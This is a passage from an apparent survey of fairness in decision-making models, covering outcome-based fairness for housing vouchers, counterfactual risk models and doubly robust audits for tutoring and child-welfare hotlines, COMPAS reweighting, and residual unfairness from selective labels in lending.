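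Ravishankar and colleagues recommend training the network many times and keeping the solution with the lowest total. That avoids getting stuck in a poor solution, but it doesn't help when the solution with the lowest total is one an agency wouldn't want. Setting λ near 1 makes the network close more of the gap. An agency that cares about staying within a budget, or about nobody losing a voucher, would still need to add those constraints.

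### Real records with generated outcomes

The researchers also compared their network with an older method on three public datasets. German Credit classifies 1,000 account holders as good or bad credit risks. Adult records whether each of 45,222 people earned more than $50,000. Each of the 184,308 records in Heritage Health shows whether a patient spent any days in hospital that year. The groups are defined by sex in Adult and by age in the other two. The researchers treated each of these classifications as the human decision H, although only the credit rating closely resembles a decision someone made about the person.

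They then generated an outcome Y with a voucher-like effect of a = 0.6 and varied b, the gap that remains between people who received the same decision:

- In **Case I**, b = ac, so the two disparities add up.
- In **Case II**, b = −0.5ac, which hides half of the effect of the decision gap.
- In **Case III**, b = −ac, and the outcome gap is zero from the start.
- In **Case IV**, b = −1.5ac, which reverses the gap.
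- In **Case V**, b = 0 and Y = H.

The older method comes from *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013). It replaces each person's attributes with a set of probabilities of belonging to a small number of prototypes, typical profiles that the method learns. The closer a person's attributes are to a prototype, the higher the probability. Training balances three aims: both groups should be spread over the prototypes in the same way, the prototypes should preserve as much of the original information as possible, and predictions made from them should match the recorded labels. Each prototype has its own prediction, and a person's prediction is the average of these, weighted by that person's probabilities. If the groups are spread identically, their average predictions are therefore equal.

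Zemel and colleagues intended an impartial body to build the prototypes and a company such as a lender to see only the prototypes, not the original attributes. On the Adult data, the groups' probabilities for any prototype differed by at most 0.0027. The method does not include an outcome that comes after the decision, so it equalizes H without directly controlling Y. With c near zero, the remaining outcome gap, ac + b, should be about b.

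The results agree with this. The table gives the outcome gap on test data, averaged over ten random splits of each dataset.

| | German Credit, new | German Credit, older | Adult, new | Adult, older | Heritage Health, new | Heritage Health, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case I | 0.019 | 0.061 | 0.070 | 0.120 | 0.001 | 0.054 |
| Case II | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.002 | 0.025 |
| Case III | 0.017 | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0.111 | 0.001 | 0.052 |
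| Case IV | 0.022 | 0.079 | 0.005 | 0.167 | 0.003 | 0.078 |
| Case V | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The new method leaves smaller gaps wherever b isn't zero. In Case V, where equal decisions are enough, the older method does slightly better on two of the three datasets. The comparison mostly shows that a method designed to equalize Y gets closer to equality in Y than one designed to equalize H. Zemel and colleagues pointed out that their framework could also hold the groups' rates at chosen unequal values. A more demanding comparison would have estimated a and b and set the older method's rates to differ by −b/a.

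One large gap remains, 0.070 in Case I on Adult. Ravishankar and colleagues write that changing H alone cannot remove all of it. But the outcome gap in this case is 0.6c − 0.1, which is zero if women receive the favourable decision 17 percentage points more often than men. Such rates are possible, so the gap more likely remains because of the network's single added node or the training. The network probably lowered men's rate of favourable decisions towards zero without raising women's.

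In Case V on German Credit, the random choice of training records determined whether the network's correction lowered one age group's rate (five of the ten splits) or raised the other group's (the other five). On Adult, nine of ten splits lowered men's rate by about 20 points and left women's almost unchanged. Within each group, however, the new method adjusted people's chances much more uniformly than the older one, which raised some people's chances and lowered others'. That uniformity makes the new method's corrections easier to state as a nudge.

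On the Adult dataset, the correction relied most on whether a man was recorded as a husband. Among husbands, 45% had high incomes, compared with 9% of other men, about the same share as among women. The network reduced the gender gap by lowering husbands' log-odds. This shows where the gap in the data is concentrated, but advising a decision-maker to be stricter with husbands would be hard to defend.

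### Whether the unchanged decisions are fair

In Case III the new method changes almost nothing, because there is no outcome gap to close. On the Adult data, women therefore still receive the favourable decision 19 percentage points less often than men. The older method changes the decisions substantially to remove this difference, and women then end up 11 points ahead in the outcome.

People who want equal outcomes can argue from the purpose of the decision. An agency hands out vouchers so that people will have somewhere to live. If landlords turn away minority applicants, giving every group the same chance of a voucher leaves those applicants less likely than others to be housed, even though the agency could have offset the landlords' discrimination.

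Some organizations act on this view. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (2026) describes ARMMAN, an Indian health charity that can phone only a limited number of the mothers in its programme each week. It tries to call those who engage least, often from marginalized communities, to equalize engagement between groups. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) adds that selecting people at equal rates can widen existing differences between groups, so the paper limits the difference that remains after the decision. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) had already proposed choosing interventions so that nobody's outcome is much better because of their group.

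Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, accept that deliberately treating groups differently can produce equal results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects that a model may then have to favor members of one group over another, which conflicts with the liberal principle of treating individuals equally regardless of the results.

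The argument for equal decisions is strongest when one thinks about particular families. Take 1,000 applicants from the protected group in World 1. The agency gives vouchers to 300 of them, when the other group's rate would give vouchers to 600. The missing vouchers leave 120 fewer families housed, and the local charity's work adds 120. These effects cancel out in the total, but the families the charity helped may not be the ones the agency turned away. A family that is homeless because a caseworker disliked its race still has a complaint against the agency, even if a charity housed another family of the same race.

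Traag and Waltman's definition of bias leads to a similar conclusion. In their view, a biased decision makes everything it affects unfair, so they would call the equal housing rates unfair.

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, try to measure this kind of wrong. They suppose that each person deserves a certain decision based on their actions, efforts or abilities. Denying someone a favourable decision they deserve is discrimination, and granting one they don't deserve is preferential treatment. The degree of unfairness is the share of people whose actual decision differs from the one they deserve, and good outcomes for other people can't reduce it.

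Nobody records the decision each person deserved, so Zhang and colleagues infer it under three assumptions. The first is that people with the same relevant attributes deserve the same decision, whatever their group. The second is that errors only go against the disadvantaged group and in favour of the other. The third is that some attribute predicts what people deserve without affecting how much discrimination they face.

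They applied this method to a well-known experiment in which researchers sent out 4,870 fictitious résumés with Black- or White-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.6% of all the decisions were wrong, but that in a cluster of 100 to 200 résumés, nearly all for sales jobs, a deserving Black applicant had about a 60% chance of being turned down. An average over all jobs would hide this high rate. In their simulations, however, the method became unreliable when the errors didn't all go one way. With errors of 10% in the unexpected direction, intervals that should contain the true degree of unfairness 95% of the time did so only about 84% of the time.

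The two sides agree more than they first appear to. Zhang and colleagues let a decision-maker decide in advance how much extra support a disadvantaged group deserves, citing the philosopher John Rawls's principle that institutions should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. On this view, an agency could give more vouchers to a group that landlords mistreat, and doing so would wrong no one. Someone who cares about outcomes can likewise condemn a caseworker who refuses people out of prejudice. The two sides still disagree about Case III if prejudice caused the difference in decisions, and the network can't settle the matter because its training data don't include the reasons for the decisions.

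An agency usually can't satisfy both sides in full, as Jo and colleagues showed for vouchers. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* proves that, among people with the same attributes, no policy can equalize both decisions and outcomes if one group does better whether or not people receive the favourable decision. In Cases I to IV, the outcome gap is b with or without the favourable decision, so no policy in those tests could have equalized both. The paper instead proposes finding policies where neither the decision gap nor the outcome gap can shrink without the other growing, and picking the one with the best overall results.

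*Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) proposes a different standard, benefit fairness, under which people who would gain equally from a decision should have the same chance of receiving it, whatever their group. In the paper's invented example, surgeons can operate on half of all cancer patients. The sicker a patient is, the more an operation helps, and men tend to be sicker. Operating on the sickest half therefore saves the most lives, though men and women end up with different rates of surgery and survival. Surgery goes to 75% of men and 25% of women, and by the example's formulas, two-year survival rises from 37% to 56% for men and from 43% to 49% for women.

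If landlords refuse protected applicants who have vouchers, those applicants benefit less from a voucher, so they would receive fewer under benefit fairness. Plecko and Bareinboim therefore add a stronger version that removes any part of the difference in benefit that the decision-maker regards as discriminatory.

### From the simulation to a real agency

The network assumes that the relation between decisions and outcomes stays the same when the decisions change. The semi-simulated tests were built so that this was true. In a real city, the caseworker's unrecorded impressions could distort the network's estimate of a voucher's effect, and a large correction to the decisions could change that effect. If an agency that gave vouchers to a third of applicants began giving them to nearly all, each voucher would probably help less.

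Each experiment also divided people into just two groups, by a single attribute. A correction that equalizes outcomes between men and women might widen a gap between older and younger women. Ravishankar and colleagues list overlapping groups as future work, along with versions of the method that don't use the sensitive attribute, which the law may forbid a decision-maker to consider.

They didn't test whether nudges work on people. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) offers some related evidence from an experiment on parole decisions. Participants decided alone, with an AI's help, or with an AI and explanations about fairness. The explanations significantly reduced the differences by race and sex in accuracy, positive decision rates and false positive rates. The difference in false negative rates fell significantly for sex but not for race. Average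 accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. The explanations differed from the network's corrections, and the experiment compared people's decisions, not what happened to anyone afterwards.

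## Tutoring and child-welfare screening: when help hides need

When a school tutors struggling students and some of them pass, a model trained on the results can rate similar students as safe. Here Y = 1 is a bad outcome, such as failing an exam, and H = 1 means someone stepped in to prevent it. A group's need rate, P(Y⁰ = 1 | S = s), is the share of its members who would have the bad outcome without help.

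### Two schools

Coston and colleagues imagine a class in which tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and every boy who attends passes. The teachers have a model that perfectly predicts which students, boys or girls, would fail without a tutor. But some of the boys it flags get a tutor and pass, so an audit based on exam results counts them as false positives. In the table, which uses invented figures, North School follows this example and South School reverses it.

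| | North, boys | North, girls | South, boys | South, girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Would fail without a tutor (Y⁰ = 1) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Passed because of a tutor | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Failed (Y = 1) | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Flagged by the model | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| True positive rate, using Y | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, using Y | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
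| True positive rate, using Y⁰ | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| False positive rate, using Y⁰ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

North School's model fails equalized odds on the exam results, although it makes no mistakes about who needs a tutor. Coston and colleagues point out that a model can fail this way even when the school assigns tutoring fairly. If boys and girls attend in equal numbers but the tutoring helps only the boys, the boys' false positive rate still rises.

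In South School, twice as many boys as girls need a tutor. The school tutors the 20 boys with the lowest marks on a practice exam, and 20 students of each sex fail. A model trained on these results learns that boys with very low marks pass. It flags exactly the students who failed, so it satisfies equalized odds, but it misses half the boys who need a tutor. If the school tutored only flagged students the following year, boys with very low marks would lose their tutors and fail.

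Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, simulate a less extreme school. In the simulation, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students need tutoring. Before the school has a model, it tutors 60% of the minority students in need and 40% of the majority students in need. The model satisfies equalized odds on exam results, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups.

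If tutoring never works, the model finds 80% of the students in need in each group. If tutoring always works, it finds 38% in the minority and 52% in the majority, according to the simulation's formulas. In that case, a school that tutored exactly the flagged students would cut the share of needy minority students with a tutor from 60% to 38% and raise the majority's share from 40% to 52%. The minority group loses because the school had been helping it more, so more of its need was missing from the results. Mishler and colleagues find that minority students are worse off than before whenever tutoring works for more than half of the students who would otherwise fail.

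### Predicting risk without help

A model trained on everyone's recorded outcomes estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome among people with attributes X under the decisions made at the time. Coston and colleagues call this the observational model. Someone deciding whom to help needs E[Y⁰ | X], the average outcome among those people if none of them received help. Coston and colleagues call a model of this the counterfactual model.

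The two models can rank people in opposite orders. Suppose help removes nine tenths of a family's risk. One kind of family has a 60% risk without help, and the agency helps 80% of them. Their recorded rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 6%, or about 17%. Another kind has a 30% risk without help, and the agency helps only 10% of them, so their recorded rate is about 27%. The observational model therefore ranks the 30% families as riskier than the 60% families. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that researchers shouldn't treat a prediction system as only a prediction problem, because it works as a policy intervention once an agency uses it.

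The counterfactual model learns only from people who received no help:

E[Y⁰ | X] = E[Y⁰ | X, H = 0] = E[Y | X, H = 0].

The first step assumes that, among people with the same file, those who got help and those who didn't would have fared equally well without it. The second step holds because an unhelped person's recorded outcome is Y⁰. Researchers can therefore train the model on unhelped people and apply it to everyone.

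These steps rely on the three assumptions from the voucher example, and Coston and colleagues defend each of them for a child-abuse hotline, where H = 1 means that the county investigates a call:

- Investigating one family probably doesn't change what happens to another. Siblings do affect each other, so the researchers gave all the children in a family the same value of H.
- The file probably holds most of what call screeners use to decide.
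- Every kind of call must have some chance of going without an investigation. The researchers can drop calls that the county is almost certain to investigate, since nobody needs a risk score for those.

South School violates the last assumption if it tutors every boy with very low marks, because its records then include no untutored boys with marks that low.

In Coston and colleagues' simulations, the observational model still severely underestimated the risk of people who had received help, even when it was given H as an extra input. That makes sense if a helped person's score still describes their risk *with* help.

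### The doubly robust estimator

An auditor checking a model against Y⁰ has a similar problem, because nobody recorded Y⁰ for the people who got help. Checking the model against Y penalizes a good counterfactual model for each person the help rescued. Checking it only on people who got no help avoids this, but they may differ from those who did. For instance, a hotline tends to investigate families with long histories, and a model may rank those families better because it has more information about them.

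Coston and colleagues use a doubly robust estimator, a standard tool in causal inference, to cover everyone. For the overall need rate it is

(1/n) Σᵢ [ ŝ₀(Xᵢ) + (1 − Hᵢ)/(1 − π̂(Xᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − ŝ₀(Xᵢ)) ].

- **ŝ₀(Xᵢ)** is the counterfactual model's estimate of person i's risk without help. Everyone has one.
- **Yᵢ − ŝ₀(Xᵢ)** is the error in that estimate, if person i received no help.
- **1 − Hᵢ** is zero for people who received help, so the formula ignores their recorded outcomes.
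- **π̂(Xᵢ)** is the estimated chance that someone with this file receives help, which statisticians call the propensity score. Dividing by 1 − π̂ makes each unhelped person stand in for similar people who were helped. If three quarters of similar people received help, each unhelped person counts four times.

In a hypothetical set of 100 calls with identical files, the county investigated 75, and 15 of the other 25 families were the subject of another call within six months. If the assumptions hold, the risk without an investigation is 15/25 = 60%. If the counterfactual model wrongly estimates 50%, it predicts 12.5 repeat calls among the 25, which is 2.5 too few. Multiplying this shortfall by four, because one in four calls was not investigated, and dividing by 100 gives a correction of 10 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 60%.

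If the risk model is right but the propensity model wrongly puts the chance of investigation at 50%, the estimate is again 60%, because the risk model's errors among the 25 add up to zero whatever weight they are given. Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because it needs only one of the two models to be correct. If both models make these mistakes, the estimate is 55%, because the weight is half as large as it should be and corrects only 5 points of the risk model's 10-point error.

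To estimate any model's true positive rate, the auditor multiplies each person's bracket by the model's prediction Ŷᵢ, averages the products, and divides by the estimated need rate. The brackets are meaningful only when averaged. With a 50% risk estimate and a weight of four, a single uninvestigated family's bracket is either 2.5 or −1.5, neither of which is a probability.

### When equal outcomes mean equal need

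South School's boys and girls failed equally often but didn't need tutors equally often. Coston and colleagues ask when equal outcome rates do imply equal need rates. A group's recorded rate is its need rate, minus the people in need who got help, plus the people who got help and had the bad outcome anyway:

P(Y = 1 | s) = P(Y⁰ = 1 | s) − P(H = 1, Y⁰ = 1 | s) + P(H = 1, Y¹ = 1 | s).

The last two terms together give the share of the group that help saved from the bad outcome, minus the share it harmed. If two groups have equal recorded rates, their need rates are equal only if this net share is the same for both groups.

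**Theorem 1** gives this requirement in another form, the balance condition. It assumes that in each group some people with Y⁰ = 0 and some with Y⁰ = 1 went without help. If recorded rates are equal, need rates are equal if and only if, for each group s,

P(H = 1, Y¹ = 1) − P(H = 1, Y¹ = 1 | s) = P(Y⁰ = 1) × [P(H = 1 | Y⁰ = 1) − P(H = 1 | Y⁰ = 1, s)].

Every tutored student in South School passes, so the left side is zero. Half of the boys in need got a tutor, compared with a third of all students in need, so the right side for boys is 0.3 × (1/3 − 1/2) = −0.05, and the condition fails.

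Coston and colleagues also give two independence conditions that together guarantee balance:

- Among people with the same Y⁰, both groups are equally likely to receive help.
- Y¹ and H, taken together, have the same distribution in both groups.

Biased treatment breaks the first condition because one group gets less help at the same level of need. A tutor who can only help boys breaks the second condition even if the school assigns tutors fairly. Balance can still hold if the differences happen to cancel out, but the researchers see no reason to expect them to.

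The independence conditions are strong enough to imply that both groups have the same rate of need, so an auditor who knew they held wouldn't have to look at the recorded outcomes, Y. Suppose an agency helps people in need more often than others, at the same rates in both groups, and also helps the same share of each group overall. Those shares can be equal only if the need rates are equal.

**Theorem 2** concerns predictive parity, which requires each prediction to come true equally often in both groups. In South School, none of the 80 unflagged boys or 80 unflagged girls fails, but without tutors 20 of those boys would fail and none of the girls would. Parity in recorded outcomes carries over to Y⁰ only if a similar balance condition holds among people with the same prediction. The corresponding independence conditions require that group membership reveal nothing more about who gets help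 once the prediction and potential outcomes are known. Coston and colleagues think this unlikely because developers train models to predict Y, not H.

**Theorem 3** covers equalized odds. Its independence conditions include equal recorded rates and equal need rates, so they cannot all hold when the groups' need rates differ. A balance condition is again necessary and sufficient.

All three theorems hold even when unrecorded factors influence who gets help. They concern the true rates, which an auditor may still be unable to estimate.

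### A simulation with equal need

Coston and colleagues tested the methods on 100,000 simulated cases. Each person belongs to one of two equally large groups and has a severity Z drawn from a standard normal distribution. The chance of a bad outcome without help is σ(Z − 0.5), where σ turns log-odds into a probability, and help cuts that chance by 90% in both groups. The chance of receiving help is also σ(Z − 0.5) in the group labeled S = 1, but it is higher in the other group, at σ(Z + 1.1).

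| | S = 0 | S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Received help | 71% | 40% |
| Bad outcome without help (Y⁰ = 1) | 40% | 40% |
| Bad outcome recorded (Y = 1) | 11% | 22% |

The bottom row is calculated from the formulas. Coston and colleagues report 17% for both groups together. Someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the protected group has twice the need.

The researchers trained an observational and a counterfactual model by logistic regression and compared them in several ways. The observational model looked better on recorded outcomes, but the counterfactual model was better on the true values of Y⁰. The doubly robust estimates came closest to this true comparison. Logistic regression was the correct form for both unhelped people's risk and the chance of receiving help, so the simulation doesn't test how the estimator performs when one of its models is wrong.

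The researchers also tried two existing fairness corrections. One, reweighing, changes how much each training record counts until the groups' recorded outcome rates are equal. The groups' rates of need were equal to begin with, but reweighing made them unequal, and the gap was larger when the treatment was more biased.

The other correction adjusts a model's scores to equalize its average errors. The researchers applied it to the counterfactual model. In the table, the miss rate is the average of 1 minus the score among people with the bad outcome, and the false alarm rate is the average score among everyone else.

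| | S = 0, before | S = 1, before | S = 0, after | S = 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, using Y | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| False alarm rate, using Y | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Miss rate, using Y⁰ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| False alarm rate, using Y⁰ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The correction closed a 2-point gap in the recorded miss rate but opened a 6-point gap in the miss rate that matters for deciding whom to help. The average score of people in need fell from 0.50 to 0.36 in the protected group and to 0.42 in the other group. An agency that relied on the corrected scores would overlook more of the people it was already neglecting.

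The damage depends on how well help works. When help cut the risk by 70% instead of 90%, the miss rates after the correction, measured against Y⁰, were 0.64 and 0.65.

### Calls to a child-abuse hotline

Coston and colleagues then used records of more than 30,000 calls to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Each record had over 1,000 attributes, including the allegations, the call worker's ratings of risk and danger, and the family's history with courts and public services. H = 1 means the county opened an investigation, and Y = 1 means somebody called about the child again within six months. Earlier research had predicted whether the county would remove a child from home, but that can happen only after an investigation, so removal data can't be used to estimate the risk to a child if the county doesn't investigate.

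Which model looked better again depended on the measure. The observational model looked better when judged by recorded outcomes, while the counterfactual model seemed to exaggerate risk and to be poorly calibrated by race. The researchers attribute the racial difference to the county investigating Black families more often, which lowered those families' recorded risk. The two models performed about equally well on uninvestigated calls alone. When judged by the doubly robust estimates, the counterfactual model ranked calls better and was well calibrated for both Black and white children, while the observational model underestimated risk for both.

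Nobody knows the true Y⁰ for these families, so the researchers also compared the scores with social workers' later decisions. After an investigation, the county may offer services to a family or place a child outside the home. If social workers judge risk competently, a good model should give these cases high scores. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the later decision scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so random guessing gives 0.50.

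| | Observational model | Counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for placement outside the home | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| AUROC for receiving services | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Placed cases caught when flagging half of all calls | about 50% | 73% |

The county was investigating about half of all calls. At that rate, the observational model would have screened out nearly half of the cases that ended in placement, which is no better than tossing a coin. It also rated more of the uninvestigated calls as high-risk than of the calls in any other group. The counterfactual model did better, though its score of 0.62 is still modest.

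Coston and colleagues didn't try the fairness corrections on these data because the outcome and error rates were already similar across races, so their evidence that such corrections can do harm comes only from the simulation.

The research models are also separate from the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, which Allegheny County's call screeners have used since August 2016. The tool estimates how likely a child is to experience harm within two years, and staff combine the score with their own judgment.

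### Correcting a model for Y⁰

Coston and colleagues measured counterfactual fairness gaps but offered no way to close them. Mishler and colleagues developed a method to do this for the counterfactual version of equalized odds. Their method randomly flips some of an existing model's yes-or-no predictions, with probabilities that depend only on the person's group and the original prediction. It uses the probabilities that minimize total error while keeping the gaps between groups below a chosen limit.

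They tried it on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 5,278 people in Broward County, Florida. Here, Y⁰ = 1 means a defendant would reoffend within two years if released before trial.

| | Black defendants, before | White defendants, before | Black defendants, after | White defendants, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, using Y⁰ | 43% | 24% | 39% | 42% |
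| False negative rate, using Y⁰ | 30% | 53% | 36% | 41% |

The method changed 9% of the predictions and raised the overall error rate from 36% to 39%. It narrowed the false positive gap mainly by labelling more white defendants high-risk, including many who wouldn't have reoffended. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell by only 4 points. The records didn't directly show who had been released, so the researchers treated anyone who left jail within three days as released. They present the analysis as an illustration of the method and avoid strong conclusions about COMPAS.

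On the Allegheny data they found a different problem. If a missed case counted as more than twice as bad as a false alarm, the method flagged every call. If a false alarm counted as more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed case, it flagged almost none. Both results satisfy counterfactual equalized odds, because a model that treats everyone alike has equal error rates, but neither helps a screener choose between calls.

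*FADE* (Mishler and Kennedy, 2021) builds a new model as a weighted combination of several others, rather than relying on a single yes-or-no prediction, and penalizes unfairness when choosing the weights. On the COMPAS data, this improved both accuracy and fairness, as measured with Y⁰.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) proves that, for almost every distribution of people, there is an available policy that every decision-maker in a broad class would prefer to one forced to satisfy equalized odds or its counterfactual version. This is a reason not to require equal error rates, but an auditor can still use Y⁰ to find out whom a model overlooks.

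In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) look for groups that a medical risk model serves badly, without naming the groups in advance. For each attribute, such as age, their method compares how the doubly robust estimates of Y⁰ are spread across the attribute's values with how the model's scores are spread. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the method splits the patients at the point of greatest difference and repeats the search within each part. Neher and Wolfson tested the method on an adapted version of Coston and colleagues' simulation, with the same 90% treatment effect and bias in treatment, and it detected the badly served groups well. In data from a heart-attack trial, the accuracy of six models varied with age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure.

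*FairLogue* (2026), a toolkit for clinical models, likewise defines error rates by the outcome patients would have without treatment, and compares them across combinations of attributes such as race and sex. *Triage Score* (2026) covers the value of decisions instead of error rates, and gives conditions for estimating that value when it is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome.

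### Factors missing from the file

A call screener may hear fear in a caller's voice, or know that a neighbor has made false reports before. If such information affects the decision to investigate and is also related to the family's real risk, uninvestigated families can't be used to reliably estimate the risk of investigated families with the same file. The doubly robust estimator can't fix this, because both of its models use only what is in the file.

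*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) offers some evidence that the concern is realistic. In transcripts of their discussions, caseworkers who disagreed with a score said that the algorithm lacked contextual knowledge and put too much weight on the past. This suggests that caseworkers use information missing from the file, but not that the information predicts what happens to the child.

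In the earlier example of 100 identical files, 75 families were investigated, and 15 of the other 25 had repeat calls. Without any assumption about the 75, the need rate could be from 15%, if none of them would have had a repeat call without an investigation, to 90%, if all of them would. The 60% estimate depends on assuming that the investigated families were like the others.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) replaces this assumption with a limit on how far the two sets of people can differ. If the investigated families' risk without an investigation was between 60% and 70%, the need rate is between 60% and 67.5%. The researchers can also report a breakdown level, which is how different the two sets would have to be for a disparity between groups to vanish. They applied the method to an Australian bank's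 loan records, where outcomes are missing for people who never took out a loan.

Another solution is to find a time when nobody received help. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) did this with Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*. Records from before the drug was available show how patients fared without it. Suppose those records imply that 90 of 100 patients would die untreated, and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of the treated patients would have survived anyway, so doctors treated between 40 and 50 of the 90 in need, or 44% to 56%. This range holds whatever unrecorded factors guided the doctors. If the ranges for two groups don't overlap, doctors treated patients in need at different rates in the two groups.

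For Paxlovid, Byun and colleagues also limited how strong unrecorded factors could be. They found racial inequity that these factors couldn't explain unless they were stronger than important recorded ones. The method requires patients' underlying risk to stay the same after the drug arrives. It would be hard to use for a child-welfare hotline that has always investigated some calls.

*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) uses more than 200,000 allegations from Michigan's hotline, which assigns calls to screeners almost at random, so every screener hears a similar mix of cases. If almost none of one screener's calls lead to foster care, nearly all of the children stay at home, and their later records show how often Black and white children in general face further maltreatment if left at home. The researchers extrapolated from screeners close to this extreme.

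They found that screeners sent calls about Black children to investigation 5 percentage points more often than calls about white children with the same potential for maltreatment at home. Adjusting for recorded details alone gave a gap of 3.7 points. Their baseline is a child who stays at home, possibly after an investigation, which differs slightly from the baseline in Allegheny County, a call that isn't investigated. Even so, this gap is close to a direct violation of the first independence condition, that both groups are equally likely to be investigated at the same level of need.

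The Michigan results also weaken the comparison with social workers' decisions in Allegheny County. Among investigated children, Michigan's investigators placed Black children in foster care 50% more often than white children with the same potential for maltreatment. If Allegheny's social workers behave similarly, a model could predict placement well partly by reproducing their bias.

It isn't obvious which group this bias harms. Among children who would face further maltreatment at home, 8.5% of calls about Black children and 4.5% of calls about white children ended in foster care. Among the other children, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Earlier research in Michigan found that foster care improves outcomes for children at risk, so Baron and colleagues suggest that the state may be leaving too many white children in dangerous homes.

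## Loans and street stops: outcomes recorded only for people the decision let into the data

A bank wants to know whether an applicant would repay a loan, which is the potential outcome Y¹. It observes this only for the applicants it approves, whereas a child-welfare agency wants to know how families would fare without help and can't observe this for the families it helps. Here H = 1 means that the bank approved the loan, and Y = 1 is a good outcome, meaning that the applicant repays the loan or would have repaid it if approved. The bank's records therefore have selective labels, because Y is recorded for every approved applicant and missing for every refused one.

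The missing outcomes of rejected applicants become important when the bank replaces its loan officers with a model. The bank trains the model and tests its fairness on approved applicants, but uses it on everyone who applies. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) use the term "residual unfairness" for the case where a model adjusted to satisfy equal opportunity on the recorded cases violates it in the full population.

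### How an adjusted model becomes unfair

Hardt and colleagues proposed an adjustment that takes a score and sets a separate threshold for each group, so that among people with Y = 1, the same share of each group meets its threshold.

Suppose 100 applicants in each group would repay a loan, and their scores have the same distribution in both groups. Suppose also that past loan officers were lenient with the S = 0 group and strict with the protected group.

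| Score | S = 0, all who would repay | S = 0, approved | S = 1, all who would repay | S = 1, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 22 | 25 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 18 | 25 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 100 | 40 |

The bank wants its model to approve 80% of the people who repay in each group. In the bank's records, the model does this if it requires a score of 0.7 from the S = 0 group, which approves 72 of 90 repayers, and 0.8 from the protected group, which approves 32 of 40. The model then satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded cases. But among all applicants who would repay, it approves 75% of the S = 0 group and only 50% of the protected group.

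In this example the adjustment created the gap. If the bank required a score of 0.7 from everybody, it would approve 75% of the people in each group who would repay. But in the bank's records that rule appears to favour the protected group, because it approves 38 of the 40 protected applicants who repaid (95%) and 80% of the other applicants who repaid.

Kallus and Zhou describe the problem with a shift, Δ. For group s and threshold θ,

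Δₛ(θ) = true positive rate in the full population − true positive rate in the recorded cases.

Their **Proposition 1** gives the gap that remains after the adjustment:

(true positive rate for S = 0) − (true positive rate for S = 1) = Δ₀(θ₀) − Δ₁(θ₁),

where both rates on the left are for the full population. The proof takes one line. The adjustment made the recorded rates equal, so they drop out of the subtraction. In the example, Δ₀ is 75 − 80 = −5 points and Δ₁ is 50 − 80 = −30 points, so the gap is 25 points.

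If the shifts are equal, there is no gap. The shifts are equal if, for example, the officers choose people by group alone. Suppose they had approved 90% of the S = 0 applicants and 40% of the protected applicants by lottery. The approved applicants in each group would then have the same mix of scores as the whole group, and both shifts would be zero. Kallus and Zhou prove that in such cases a model that is fair on the recorded data is also fair in the full population. The officers would still have discriminated severely, so a bank can't use the absence of residual unfairness as evidence that its past decisions were fair.

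### Disparate benefit of the doubt

Kallus and Zhou use stochastic dominance, an idea from economics, to say when the shifts will harm a particular group. One set of scores dominates another if, for every threshold, the share of scores above it is at least as large in the first set as in the second. In the table, the scores of approved protected applicants dominate those of the protected group as a whole. For example, 80% of the approved applicants score 0.8 or more, compared with 50% of the whole group.

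A lender that approves people with low scores gives them the benefit of the doubt. In the **strong** form of disparate benefit of the doubt, approved repayers in the S = 0 group have lower scores than that group's repayers in general, while approved repayers in the protected group have higher scores than that group's repayers in general. Then Δ₀ is never negative and Δ₁ is never positive, so no adjusted model can favour the protected group and at least one must disadvantage it. If the recorded and full distributions differ at every threshold between 0 and 1, every adjusted model disadvantages the protected group, except one that approves everybody or nobody.

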